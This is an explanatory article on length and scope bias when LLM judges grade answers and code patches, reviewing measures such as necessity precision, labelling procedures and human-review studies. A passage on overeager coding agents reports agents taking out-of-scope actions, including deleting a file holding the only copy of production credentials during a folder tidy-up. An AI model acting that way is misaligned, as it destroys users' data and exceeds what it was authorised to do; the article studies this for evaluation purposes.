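# Length and scope bias when language models grade answers and code

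## What an LLM judge does, and how length differs from scope

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) used to grade text. It either scores a single answer to a question, following marking instructions, or chooses between two answers. Older ways of grading are slow or crude. Experts cost money and get tired, and automatic metrics that count the words an answer shares with a reference text don't measure most of what makes an answer useful. In software engineering alone, *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) counted 42 studies of LLM judges: one from 2023, 15 from 2024 and 26 from 2025 up to August. In 27 of them, a judge graded generated code.

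Unrequested material, such as a longer explanation, an extra input check, a logging line or an additional feature, can also raise or lower a judge's score. Length bias is a judge's preference for longer or shorter answers beyond what quality, or a stated human standard, explains. Scope bias is a systematic difference between the credit a judge gives unrequested material and the credit human reviewers give it. Because extra material makes an answer longer, the two biases often occur together, and a study that measures only length can mistake one for the other.

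### What the judge receives and returns

Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, write the arrangement as a single function, which in words reads:

(result, explanation, feedback) = judge(evaluation type, criteria, item, references)

The evaluation type determines whether the judge scores answers or compares them. The item is the answer or answers being judged. The criteria are the qualities that matter, such as accuracy or conciseness, and the optional references are examples of good answers to compare the item with. The result may be a number, a label or a ranking. The explanation gives reasons for the result, and the feedback suggests improvements.

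These inputs usually arrive as text in a prompt, so the prompt's wording is part of the standard. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a prompt for rating the "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of details" of an answer from 1 to 10. A judge that gives a more detailed answer a higher mark under that prompt is following its instructions.

Leaving information out of a judge's prompt can do more damage than choosing a cheaper judge. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak of the company Hosho varied only what three judges received on seven public benchmarks. This mattered more than the choice of judge, although the judges' prices differed 10- to 17-fold. When a system revised its answers using feedback from a judge that lacked the material those answers had to conform to, it followed instructions less well than before any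 revision. Similarly, a judge that reads a code change without the request behind it has no basis for telling a required line from an extra one.

In pointwise grading, the judge scores one answer on its own, often on a scale of 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. In pairwise grading, it chooses the better of two answers, and some prompts allow a tie. Gu and colleagues report that pairwise choices agree with human evaluations more closely than scores do. The two formats can also give inconsistent results. Li and colleagues point out that a judge may score answer A at 5 and answer B at 4 and still fail to prefer A when it sees both. The judge's preference for length can change with the format too. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, cite work on summaries in which GPT-4 strongly favoured short texts when it graded them one at a time, but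 not when it compared them.

In rubric grading, the judge marks an answer against a list of criteria, usually weighted. An answer meets a presence-based criterion by containing something ("explains the cause of the error") and an absence-based criterion by leaving something out ("changes no other function"). A rubric makes the standard explicit, but arbitrary factors such as its ordering can still affect the result. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rankings under a fixed and a balanced ordering of the rubric. Even GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the lowest bias by the paper's measure, ranked a different answer first in 21 to 38% of cases.

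Leaderboards use such judgments to rank models. Developers use them for best-of-N selection, in which a model writes several answers and the judge picks the one to keep. In training, a judge's choices can replace human ones as data for a reward model, which learns to score answers numerically. A second model then learns to write answers that score well. Saito and colleagues warn that if the judge favours length, the second model may learn to write needlessly long answers.

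### Needed detail, padding and unrequested material

An answer may be long because the request needs the detail. It may also contain padding (words that add no new information) or unrequested material (content, correct or not, that the request neither asks for nor needs). The table gives a one-line example of each, first for a traveller's question and then for a patch, which is a set of changes to existing code submitted together. The code request comes from *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) and concerns a function that raises an error on an empty date when it should return `None`.

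| | "When does the last train leave on Sunday?" | "Make `parse_date("")` return `None`" |
|---|---|---|
| Needed detail | "23:10, from platform 4 this week because of engineering works." | The lines that return `None` for an empty string |
| Padding | "Thank you for your question about the last train on Sunday." | A comment that repeats in English what the next line does |
| Unrequested material | "The first train on Monday leaves at 05:15." | A line that writes every failed date to a log |

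Padding is the easy case because the reader loses nothing when it is removed. The last row is harder, because the traveller may be glad to know about Monday and a team with unreliable data may want the log. Scope is what a request asks for, plus what is needed to deliver it. It determines whether content belongs to the task, regardless of how good the content is.

Someone still has to decide what is needed. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) defines a "minimal sufficient answer" as the shortest correct reply that leaves an ordinary user with nothing more to ask, and measures how far a model's answer exceeds it. This method suits the questions the paper covers, which are limited to those where annotators broadly agree that a short answer is best. For code, Goel and colleagues remove the parts of a patch one at a time and rerun the task's tests. Necessity precision is the share of separately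 removable parts whose removal makes the tests fail. In their date example, an agent submits the fix along with a type check, a debugging log line and a renamed variable. Only removing the fix makes a test fail, so the patch has a necessity precision of 1/4.

Several studies of such patches use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks from GitHub issues in open-source Python projects. A coding agent sees the issue and the code, and hidden tests check that its patch fixes the issue and breaks nothing else (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, citing faulty tests and models that had seen solutions in training (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Each task still comes with the developers' own patch for comparison.

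On these tasks, the median model in the study by Goel and colleagues changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers had. Excluding test files, the ratio was 1.09. Of the edits that either weren't needed to pass the task's tests or couldn't be graded by them, 61% were in test files, 13% in documentation and 21% in code. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats the length of agents' patches as an obstacle to checking them. Extra tests take time to read, but a reviewer may well want them, and a line count doesn't distinguish them from extra features.

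*When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) describes a bug that can be fixed by changing one line. GPT-5.4 inserted 60 lines, which validate the input, convert data types, mask missing values and resample a curve. Both versions pass the same five tests, so almost all the added length is code that neither the bug nor the tests required.

An answer can also exceed its scope without getting longer. Suppose a developer asks for a spelling correction in an error message, and the patch also changes a timeout from 30 seconds to 10. The extra change affects an unrelated line but adds no lines to the file. Similarly, an editor asked only to proofread might change "may" to "will", which alters the claim but not the word count. Controlling for length would not catch either change. *ANCHOR* (2026), which tests whether coding agents respect the constraints on a task, treats scope separately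 from task success. One of its examples is an agent that fixes a bug in one file but also reorganises neighbouring modules, despite an instruction to keep changes local.

### Bias as a difference from a standard

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers and picks the longer one in 62. This alone doesn't establish bias, because the longer answers may be better. If human reviewers pick the longer answer in 55 of the same pairs, the judge's excess is 7 points. Measuring from 50 would give 12, but that assumes length has nothing to do with quality. Saito and colleagues contrast verbosity with gender or race, which should have no bearing on a decision. They say a grader should take verbosity into account, but that it is difficult to decide how much.

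The 7 points are a net figure, and different patterns of disagreement can produce them. Saito and colleagues' own measure keeps the two directions apart:

bias = P(judge disagrees | humans chose the shorter answer) − P(judge disagrees | humans chose the longer answer)

If the judge took the longer answer in 15 of the 45 pairs where people preferred the shorter, and the shorter answer in 8 of the other 55, it picked the longer answer 62 times in all, and the measure is 15/45 − 8/55, or about 0.19. A positive value means the judge leans towards longer answers, and a negative value means it leans towards shorter ones. The first measurements, on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were positive. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which used a different method, found that one judge, Claude Sonnet 4, preferred concise answers. The measure and the excess can differ. With 10 disagreements in each direction, the judge picks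 the longer answer as often as people do, so the excess is zero, but the measure is still 0.04. A hundred pairs is also a small sample, and a judge with no lean would produce a split at least as uneven as 15 to 8 about one time in five.

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. The bias varies by judge. *BayesJudge* (2026) measured almost none in DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a strong preference for the second answer in Claude Haiku 4.5. Pairwise studies therefore need to show the judge each pair twice, with the order swapped. Saito and colleagues count contradictory verdicts as a draw.

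Scope bias works the same way, but it concerns credit instead of choices. If reviewers add half a point for an unrequested log line and the judge adds a full point, the judge over-credits it by half a point. If both add a full point, there is no scope bias, no matter how little the log line had to do with the request.

Human choice is the most obvious standard, but it includes people's own preferences. In the data that Saito and colleagues used, people also leaned towards longer answers, and *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual comparison, found that people favoured length slightly more than LLM judges did. A judge that matches such reviewers exactly has no length bias by this standard, even though it still rewards length. The choice of reviewers also matters, since developers may weigh criteria differently from a judge, and the person who asks for an answer may not be the one who uses it. *How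 Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) examined 33 pieces of feedback that at least two of six models had rated highly. The models favoured wide coverage, which did not necessarily make the feedback more useful to learners.

Test results don't depend on taste, but they cover only the behaviour that the tests exercise. Goel and colleagues found that 33% of the separately removable code parts in the developers' own patches were unneeded when judged by the task tests alone. The figure fell to 3% when they also counted a part as needed if removing it changed behaviour that the developers' patch had introduced. This second rule is generous to developers, because any behaviour their own patch adds passes it, but the gap still shows how much deliberate work a test suite can miss.

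Tests can also require more than the task description does. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and in 18.8% of them the tests checked for functionality that the description never mentioned. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three, so a patch that fixed only the described bug would fail. The share across the whole benchmark is probably lower, because the audit covered only tasks that o3 had trouble with.

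Tests also don't measure how a patch will affect later work. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes a case in which developers and an agent each made a scheduling module run under Python 3. The developers defined the missing names once for the whole module, while the agent rewrote only the lines that the task exercised. Both versions passed. On a later task, 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version, in code unrelated to that task. The narrower patch was worse here, but the paper chose the case as an illustration, so we can't infer from it how often this happens.

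The third standard is known equal quality, and it is the only one for which 50 in 100 is the right baseline. The judge in the example would show 12 points of bias by this standard. *Judging the Judges* constructs pairs of equal quality by adding filler to an answer, while *AudioJudge* (2025) selects pairs of spoken answers that people rated as ties. Neither method guarantees equality. Filler wastes the reader's time, so a padded answer is arguably worse than the original. If the people rating the answers like length, a tie between a long answer and a short one may mean that the short one had better content.

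## Deciding what the task asked for

Scope bias concerns the credit a judge gives to unrequested material, so measuring it starts with deciding what the task asked for. It's best to decide this before reading any responses, because a well-made extra can look like something the task required.

### Labelling the parts of a response

The procedure below uses four labels, plus a fifth for cases that nobody can settle.

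1. Write down the scope from the request and any standing rules that apply to it, such as a project's guide for contributors. Note what the request leaves open.
2. Split the response into the smallest parts that someone could remove separately. In prose this is usually a sentence or a claim, and in a patch it is a block of changed lines.
3. Label a part *requested* if the request names it.
4. Take each remaining part out, on paper or in practice. If something requested then stops working or making sense, or if the response now breaks a standing rule, label the part *needed*.
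5. Everything else is unrequested. Ask the person who made the request, or whoever will maintain the result, whether they would keep it. Label it *welcome* or *unwanted* and write one sentence giving the reason.
6. If the labellers can't decide, label the part *unsure* instead of forcing a choice.

The "unsure" label and the one-sentence reason come from a labelling protocol by Goel and colleagues. Their protocol also hides from the labellers which model wrote the patch, and this is worth copying.

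Suppose the request is "make `load_config` return `None` when the file is missing", and the project's guide requires a test with every bug fix. Response A contains the fix and one test. Response B contains the same fix and test, plus schema validation, a log line, a retry wrapper and a README edit.

| Part | Found in | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return `None` for a missing file | A and B | Requested | The request names it. |
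| Test that calls `load_config` on a missing file | A and B | Needed | The project's guide requires a test. |
| README sentence about the new return value | B | Welcome | Callers must now handle `None`, and the maintainer wants them to know. |
| Log line naming each file that loads | B | Welcome | The maintainer uses the log to see which settings a server picked up. |
| Schema validation | B | Unwanted | Some files that used to load now raise an error. |
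| Retry wrapper | B | Unwanted | An unreadable file now delays start-up by two seconds before the error appears. |

Several of these labels depend on facts that aren't in the response. Without the guide's rule, the test would be labeled "welcome" instead of "needed". A team that keeps its settings on an unreliable network drive might be glad to have the retry wrapper. Two teams can therefore label B differently without either being wrong, and labels made for one project may not suit another. The rubric still has to set how many points each part earns.

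### Comparing a response with a minimal one

Labelling by hand is slow, so researchers have looked for measures of excess that a program can calculate. For prose, *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* does this with a benchmark called YapBench. Its authors wrote a minimal sufficient answer to each of 304 prompts, cutting it until any further cut would have made it wrong or unclear. They rewrote or dropped prompts when reviewers kept disagreeing about the minimum. The excess is then a subtraction, in characters:

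excess = max(0, length of the answer − length of the minimal answer)

For "Who wrote 1984?" the minimal answer is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters. "George Orwell wrote 1984." exceeds that by 12 characters, while the wrong answer "Arthur Koestler" exceeds it by only 2, because the benchmark doesn't check correctness. According to the paper, the factual and coding questions are too easy for this to matter, but using the method on harder questions would require a separate correctness check. The count also doesn't distinguish padding from unrequested information. When asked for the largest planet, several models added Jupiter's diameter, and those characters count the same as padding like "Great question!"

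A model's overall score is the average of its median excess in three categories of prompt. Of 76 models, the old GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest score, at 22.7 characters. A single model's excess can vary a lot between categories. GPT-5.2's median excess was 21 characters on requests for a single line of code, but 190 on empty or vague messages, where the ideal reply is a short acknowledgement or request for clarification. A grader used on both kinds of message needs to measure the excess separately for each.

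For code, the equivalent of a minimal answer is a reference patch. Zhu and colleagues took working solutions to 400 Python problems and broke each in one or two places, so they knew a minimal repair, which was to undo the damage. They then counted how many tokens (names, operators and punctuation marks) a model had inserted, deleted or replaced, as a share of the longer version of the code. Writing d for that share:

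excess = d(broken code, model's repair) − d(broken code, reference repair)

A repair can differ from the reference without being excessive. In a blinded audit of 100 high-excess repairs, one annotator found unnecessary edits in 82.3% of the cases they could decide. The rest were valid alternative fixes. Many of the unnecessary edits resemble those in Response B. Of 530 high-excess repairs by five models, 64% added broad validation, checks or fallbacks, and 24% added features such as plotting.

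*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) also plants known bugs and calculates what share of a model's edits were necessary. Models such as GPT-5.1-Codex passed more than 76% of the unit tests, yet fewer than 45% of their edits were necessary, even when they were prompted to debug minimally.

Nobody knows the minimal patch for a real issue in a large project, so researchers use the developers' patch instead. In *Refine After Generation*, Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) compared successful patches from 28 repair systems with the developers' patches on SWE-bench Verified. The median system added and deleted 122% more lines in total than the developers did. Four systems exceeded 1,000%, and these four also most often left test changes or bug-reproduction scripts in their patches, so their line counts greatly overstate how much working code a reviewer would have to check. Test files don't explain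 all the extra lines, though, since the median system also added 44% more branching than the developers did.

A grader can't use a reference patch to tell welcome additions from unwanted ones either. If the developers had fixed `load_config` in two lines and changed nothing else, B's README sentence and schema validation would both count as excess.

### Removing one part at a time

The third approach, the removal method used to calculate necessity precision, doesn't need a model answer. Goel and colleagues apply it to patches that pass the task's tests.

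1. Compare each file before and after the patch, and split the changes into units. A unit is a continuous block of changed lines, and blocks with no more than one unchanged line between them count as a single unit. A new or deleted file is also one unit.
2. Sort the units into code, tests, documentation, configuration, and changes to comments or formatting.
3. Restore the original lines of one unit and leave the rest of the patch in place.
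4. Rerun the task's tests, including those that passed before the patch.
5. Mark the unit as needed if any test fails, or if the code can no longer be parsed. Otherwise mark it as unneeded.
6. Put the unit back and repeat with the next one.

For a patch with N units, where n(u) is 1 if unit u is needed and 0 if it isn't:

necessity precision = (n(u₁) + n(u₂) + … + n(u_N)) / N

The researchers' main measure uses code units only. Response B has four: the fix, the schema validation, the log line and the retry wrapper. Only removing the fix makes the missing-file test fail, so B's necessity precision on code is 1/4. Response A's one code unit is needed, so A scores 1.

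The result depends on how the changes are laid out. The calculation for B assumes that the log line is in a block of its own. If the log line had been directly above `return None`, the two lines would have formed one unit. The log line would then have counted as needed along with the fix, and B would have scored 1/3.

Duplicated work causes the opposite error. Suppose B returned `None` in two places, once after checking whether the file exists and once after catching the error from trying to open it. Removing either one alone would not make a test fail, so both would count as unneeded, even though removing both would undo the fix.

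### Results for 18 models

Goel and colleagues applied the method to 7,660 successful runs by 18 models, all using GitHub's Copilot CLI coding agent. Of these, 6,728 were on SWE-bench Verified and 932 on DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages.

Most of the agents' extra changes on SWE-bench Verified were test edits, which can't be graded by removing them because the benchmark resets the test files before it runs its own tests. To check whether the added tests were useful, the researchers planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched code of 271 tasks. The agents' tests caught 68% of the bugs, compared with 46% for the existing tests in the same files and 77% for the benchmark's own tests. This is some reason to label such tests as welcome.

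On code, the agents did slightly better than the developers, with a mean necessity precision of 0.887 against 0.864 for the developers' patches. Eleven models left less unneeded code than the developers, three (all versions of Gemini Flash) left more, and four showed no significant difference. Both averages are inflated because a successful patch with a single code unit automatically scores 1, and half of the developers' patches had only one. Among patches with at least two code units, the agents averaged about 0.75 and the developers 0.73.

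The mix was different on DeepSWE's longer tasks, where code made up 58% of the extra edits. A grader for feature work therefore can't assume that most extra lines will be tests. Necessity on code also fell, to 0.797 for the agents and 0.785 for the developers.

A model's pass rate was a poor guide to how much unneeded code it left. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each solved about 81% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded code units per task and Gemini left 1.23. On DeepSWE, the models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code.

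The unneeded code was rarely left over from debugging. The researchers traced each unit of code to the step of the run that last changed it, and used an LLM to classify most of the steps. Of the 3,987 unneeded units, 154 (about 4%) came from exploring, reproducing the bug or trying things out, while 83% came from steps that wrote the fix. A judge told to look for forgotten print statements would therefore miss nearly all of the unneeded code.

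### Why a stricter check reverses the comparison

By the tests alone, 33% of the developers' code units are unneeded (434 of 1,317, pooled across all patches). This is consistent with the developers' score of 0.864, which averages one score per patch and includes all the single-unit patches that score 1.

Most of that 33% reflects gaps in the tests. The developers of `load_config` might also have made it return `None` when the path is a folder. If no test tries a folder, the tests still pass without that line, even though the developers wrote it on purpose.

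To allow for such gaps, Goel and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol write short scripts that call the changed code with various inputs and print what happens. They ran the scripts on three versions of the program: with the full patch, with the patch minus one unit, and with the developers' patch. Under the stricter of two rules they tried, a unit also counts as needed if removing it changes the program's behaviour and the developers' version behaves like the full patch. Under the looser rule, any change in behaviour is enough.

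| A unit counts as needed if removing it... | Agents | Developers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| makes a test fail | 0.887 | 0.864 | +2.3 points |
| makes a test fail, or loses behaviour that the developers' patch also has | 0.925 | 0.970 | −4.5 points |
| makes a test fail, or changes any behaviour | 0.978 | 0.970 | +0.8 points |

The stricter check favours the developers because it uses their own patch as the standard. Of the developers' units that the tests had marked as unneeded and the scripts could check, it counted 84% as needed. Removing the agents' units in the same category changed the program's behaviour even more often, in 89% of cases, but the developers' version matched the agent's full patch in only 35%. In another 45%, the developers' version behaved like the agent's patch without the unit, so the agent had added behaviour that the developers had not.

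That 45% would include B's schema validation, along with any sensible safeguard the developers hadn't thought of. So neither the first row of the table nor the reversal shows whether agents over-edit more or less than people. For grading, it matters more that most of the unneeded code changes what the program does, so a reviewer can't skip it as harmless.

### Self-audits and missing human labels

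A cheaper option is to ask a model which parts of a patch are unnecessary. Goel and colleagues showed 6,345 of the successful patches to the models that had written them, or to closely related models where the original wasn't available. Each model had to justify every block of changes and drop any it couldn't. By the stricter check, 66% of the code blocks they dropped were unneeded, but the models found only 36% of the unneeded code. The cuts also broke 1.8% of the patches that the researchers retested.

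Automatic pruning had the opposite weakness. It removed a unit whenever the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed without it. This found 67% of the unneeded code, but more than half of what it removed was needed, and only 89% of the pruned patches still solved the task. It also required a usable test command from the agent's run, which 2,495 patches had.

If an LLM judge is asked whether each change is necessary and does no better than the models in the audit, it will let about two thirds of the unneeded code through. A judge from a different model family might do better or worse, since the audit tested models only on their own work or that of a closely related model.

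All of these percentages treat the stricter check as correct, and no human labels exist yet to confirm it. The researchers have prepared 80 code units for people to label as required, over-editing or unsure, but so far only two LLMs have labelled them. The LLMs agreed on 72 of the 80, though two labellers who both use one label most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.63. In the planned study, people will see the LLMs' labels before approving or overriding them, which the researchers acknowledge could sway their choices.

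Instead of using human labels, the researchers checked whether the method picks out code in functions that the developers never touched. Given one unit from such a function and one from elsewhere, ranking them by the method's verdict is correct 72% of the time (counting ties as half), while ranking them by size is no better than guessing. This is some evidence that removal measures more than size, but the check again uses the developers' patch as the standard. It doesn't show whether a reviewer would want the flagged code gone, and maintainers also reject many patches that pass every test.

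### Requests that leave the boundary open

The `load_config` request names the function to change. Suppose it had said only "a missing settings file shouldn't crash the program", and that a command-line tool and a server both call `load_config`, but only the tool can run on default settings. One developer might change `load_config` so that both callers receive `None`. Another might catch the error in the command-line tool and leave `load_config` unchanged.

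Both patches are short, and both can pass every available test because nobody has decided which behavior is correct, so no test checks for it. Either could still be wrong, so the narrower patch isn't necessarily the one that respects the scope. The change to the shared function might let the server start without its settings. The local change might leave the server crashing when the team wanted the same rule everywhere, and it creates a special case that someone has to remember later.

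Labellers should first look for evidence that establishes the boundary, such as documentation that says what the server should do. If they find any, the boundary is part of the scope even though the request doesn't state it, and they can label the patches as usual. If they find none, they should label both routes "unsure", and neither patch should lose credit for crossing a boundary that nobody specified.

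It also helps to record separately whether the response pointed out the choice. An agent that stops to ask which behaviour the team wants will fail any test of the new behaviour because it has delivered no code. Whether it was right to ask depends on how much the team minds an interruption compared with a wrong guess. The team has to decide this before grading, because otherwise the tests will favour guessing by default.

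### Stating the boundary changes the behaviour

Spelling out the scope in the request makes it easier to label actions as in or out of scope, but it can also change what the model does. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, measured this effect with OverEager-Gen, which builds test scenarios in which an agent can finish a harmless task without overstepping. They count an action as out of scope if it changes something or reads sensitive files and the request doesn't authorise it, explicitly or implicitly. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy up a folder of five files. Three of the four agents tested deleted a file that held the only copy of a set of production credentials.

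The researchers wrote 76 scenarios, each in two versions that were identical except that one also stated what the agent was allowed to do. They ran both versions in the coding agent Claude Code with three models.

| Model | Out-of-scope runs, boundary stated | Out-of-scope runs, boundary not stated |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

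Scenarios that state the boundary mostly test whether an agent follows a written rule. Users usually depend on the agent to work out the limits for itself, which the scenarios test when they leave the boundary unstated.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Qu and colleagues picked the 76 scenarios by hand. When they also varied the wording, the files and other features across a larger set, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6. Results also varied between repeated runs of the small set, where MiniMax-M2.7 overstepped in 21.1% of runs on one occasion and 6.6% on another. The software around the model mattered more than the stated boundary. On the 500 scenarios of the main benchmark, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, an agent that asks before continuing.

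Something similar happens with patches. When Zhu and colleagues asked models to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average excess across 50 model settings fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 points. Luo and colleagues, however, found that repair systems explicitly told to keep patches small produced patches about as large as systems without that instruction. Their comparison is weaker evidence about prompts because the systems differed in many other ways, whereas Zhu and colleagues changed only the instruction. But the tasks differed too, and an instruction that works on a short function may do less for an agent that revises its patch several times in a large project.

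In a test of scope, the written scope from step 1 should go to the labellers and the judge but not to the model under test, which should get only the request as a user would write it. If the `load_config` request ended with "and change nothing else", a model that normally writes Response B might well write Response A, and the test would no longer show how the model behaves without that instruction.

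## Comparing the judge with human reviewers

Even after labelling a log line as unrequested, a team needs human verdicts on the same responses to find out whether the judge gives it too much or too little credit. The team also needs to know how much those verdicts vary between reviewers, because a second reviewer, like the judge, would sometimes disagree with the first.

### Collecting human verdicts

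A March 2026 study by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, is a good example to follow for this comparison. METR examined whether patches that pass the SWE-bench Verified tests would also satisfy the people who maintain the projects. Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged (accepted into their main code).

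Maintainers are well suited to this question because they have to maintain the code they accept. An earlier, smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), relied on METR staff, who compared 15 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the developers' versions and found none ready to merge. Staff can check a patch against a project's written standards, but they have to guess whether its maintainers would object to an extra type check.

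In the 2026 study, METR asked the maintainers to review as they normally would, with two exceptions. The projects' automatic checks couldn't run on old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automated grader built from tests. It also told them to ignore whether a patch included its own tests, because nobody had pushed the agents to write proper ones.

The second instruction changes the standard a good deal. Four of the patches in the 2025 study passed the developers' tests, and the staff marked all four down for inadequate test coverage. Under the 2026 instructions, none of them would have lost credit for that. A judge therefore needs the same instructions as the reviewers. Otherwise, a difference in instructions will look like bias in the judge.

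The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason for any rejection. They also estimated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. To measure scope bias, a team should also ask reviewers whether they would keep each unrequested part, as in the labelling procedure, because a single verdict on the whole patch doesn't show which part swayed the reviewer.

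The maintainers didn't know which patches came from a model. METR doesn't claim they couldn't guess, since AI-written code often has a recognisable style and the human patches were already in the projects' public history. Imperfect blinding is a particular problem when studying excess code, because a long patch full of defensive checks may lead reviewers to think a model wrote it. Those who distrust AI code may then mark the patch down for that belief as well as for the checks.

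Several models had attempted each issue, so the maintainers saw the same issue more than once. METR split the reviews into waves in which no issue appeared twice, then checked whether maintainers became stricter or more lenient from wave to wave. The estimated change was 1.6 percentage points per wave, with a standard error of 3.7, so there was no sign that their standards shifted.

### How far the reviewers disagree

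The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though their own projects had previously accepted them all. Many of the rejections were over finishing touches. On average, they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to mergeable.

METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected. It treated the 68% as a ceiling and divided each model's merge rate by it, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time scored 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated score (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without it.

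That standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%, which is based on only 47 patches. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 29 points, so its size is less certain than the published error suggests. Dividing by the human rate also assumes that maintainers reject sound AI patches about as often as sound human ones.

Each patch had only one reviewer, so the study can't separate strict reviewers from weak patches. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one maintainer in the study, so its larger gap may reflect the project, the patches or that maintainer's taste.

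Having several people review each item avoids this problem and provides a human baseline for the judge's accuracy. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that individual reviewers don't always match the majority, so a judge's score against the majority label is hard to interpret without knowing how often a person would match it. Suppose each reviewer independently picks the better of two answers 80% of the time. The majority of three reviewers will then pick it about 90% of the time, and a fourth reviewer will agree with that majority only about 74% of the time. A judge that scores 74% is therefore doing as well as another person would, even though the score looks mediocre.

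*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this comparison into a test. The test leaves out one reviewer at a time and counts how often the judge matches the remaining reviewers at least as well as the omitted reviewer does. The judge passes if it does well enough against at least half of the reviewers, with some allowance because it costs less than a human. The test needs at least three reviewers and 50 to 100 items.

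It also needs the same people to review every item, which is often impractical. Omar and colleagues' method needs only at least three human labels per item, from any reviewers. They measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like Cohen's kappa but works with any number of reviewers.

1. Draw a random sample of items, allowing repeats, until it is as large as the original set.
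2. For each sampled item, draw three of its human labels, and calculate the agreement across the whole sample. Call this H.
3. Swap one label in each group of three for the judge's label and calculate the agreement again. Call this M.
4. Repeat many times. The judge passes if M − H + margin is above zero in at least 95% of the repeats.

By default, the margin is a tenth of the human disagreement, 0.1 × (1 − H), where H is the reviewers' agreement, with a correction for larger groups. If H is 0.60, agreement must stay at or above 0.56 when the judge is swapped in. If H is 0.90, the limit is 0.89. About 100 items are often enough for the test, but the researchers advise against running it when H is below 0.2, because the reviewers then share too little opinion for a judge to preserve.

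One study tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asked for reasoning first, the judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations (35%). With the best of five prompting methods for each judge, they passed in 95 (47%). The outcome depended mainly on the task, so a pass on one kind of grading is weak evidence that a judge will pass on another.

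A judge can pass a test of agreement with human reviewers and still have a scope bias. If it is more consistent than a typical reviewer on ordinary patches, the agreement it gains there can make up for what it loses by giving too much credit for every unrequested feature. Testing for scope bias therefore requires a separate set of about 100 items that contain unrequested material, and a record of whether the judge scored each one higher or lower than the reviewers did.

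### How much of the gap is excess

The automated grader in METR's study was a test suite, which ran the code and gave no credit or penalty for length. The study's 24-point result therefore doesn't measure how much unrequested code a grader accepts, and it isn't evidence about LLM judges. An LLM judge that reads the patch might catch what the tests missed, or might reward it.

The reasons for rejection don't separate excess code from other faults either. Maintainers could choose between a failure of the core function, damage to other code, and poor code quality. Poor code quality included verbose code, departures from the project's standards, and other faults of style, so a patch too short to follow the project's conventions falls into the same category as one with needless checks.

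METR also removed leftover debugging files from most of the patches before the maintainers reviewed them, and told the maintainers to ignore such files in the first few. This was fair to the agents, which had not been told to clean up, but it means METR's study misses one kind of unrequested material. Reviewers would probably have objected to these files, which were most common in the bloated patches that Luo and colleagues measured.

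In one task from METR's 2025 study, an agent had to write a function that cuts up a string without splitting emoji. Its version passed all 26 of the developers' test cases, and reviewers considered its core code functionally identical to the human version. They still noted that it was more verbose, checked the types of its inputs redundantly and didn't use an existing function that counted the characters. This excess was one reason the patch couldn't be merged, along with inadequate tests and documentation.

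Human reviewers can overlook excess too. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, 2026) found that AI-written contributions contained more redundant code than human ones, yet drew more neutral or positive comments from reviewers. Reviewers can comment politely on code they don't approve of, so this doesn't prove that they missed the redundancy. If they did, a judge that caught it would disagree with them and appear biased against extra code. When a judge and the reviewers consistently differ in one direction, it's worth showing the reviewers the disputed parts and asking them again before correcting the judge.

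### What developers and judges reward in code

Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, compared LLM judges directly with the developers who had requested the code. Their method, TRACE (Tool for Rubric Analysis in Code Evaluation), uses choices that people made between two AI responses while working or chatting. There were about 500 choices in each of three settings:

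- **Completion.** A programmer sees two suggestions for the code at the cursor and inserts one.
- **Chat.** A user asks a coding question and picks the better of two replies.
- **Edits.** A programmer selects some code, says how to change it and picks one of two results.

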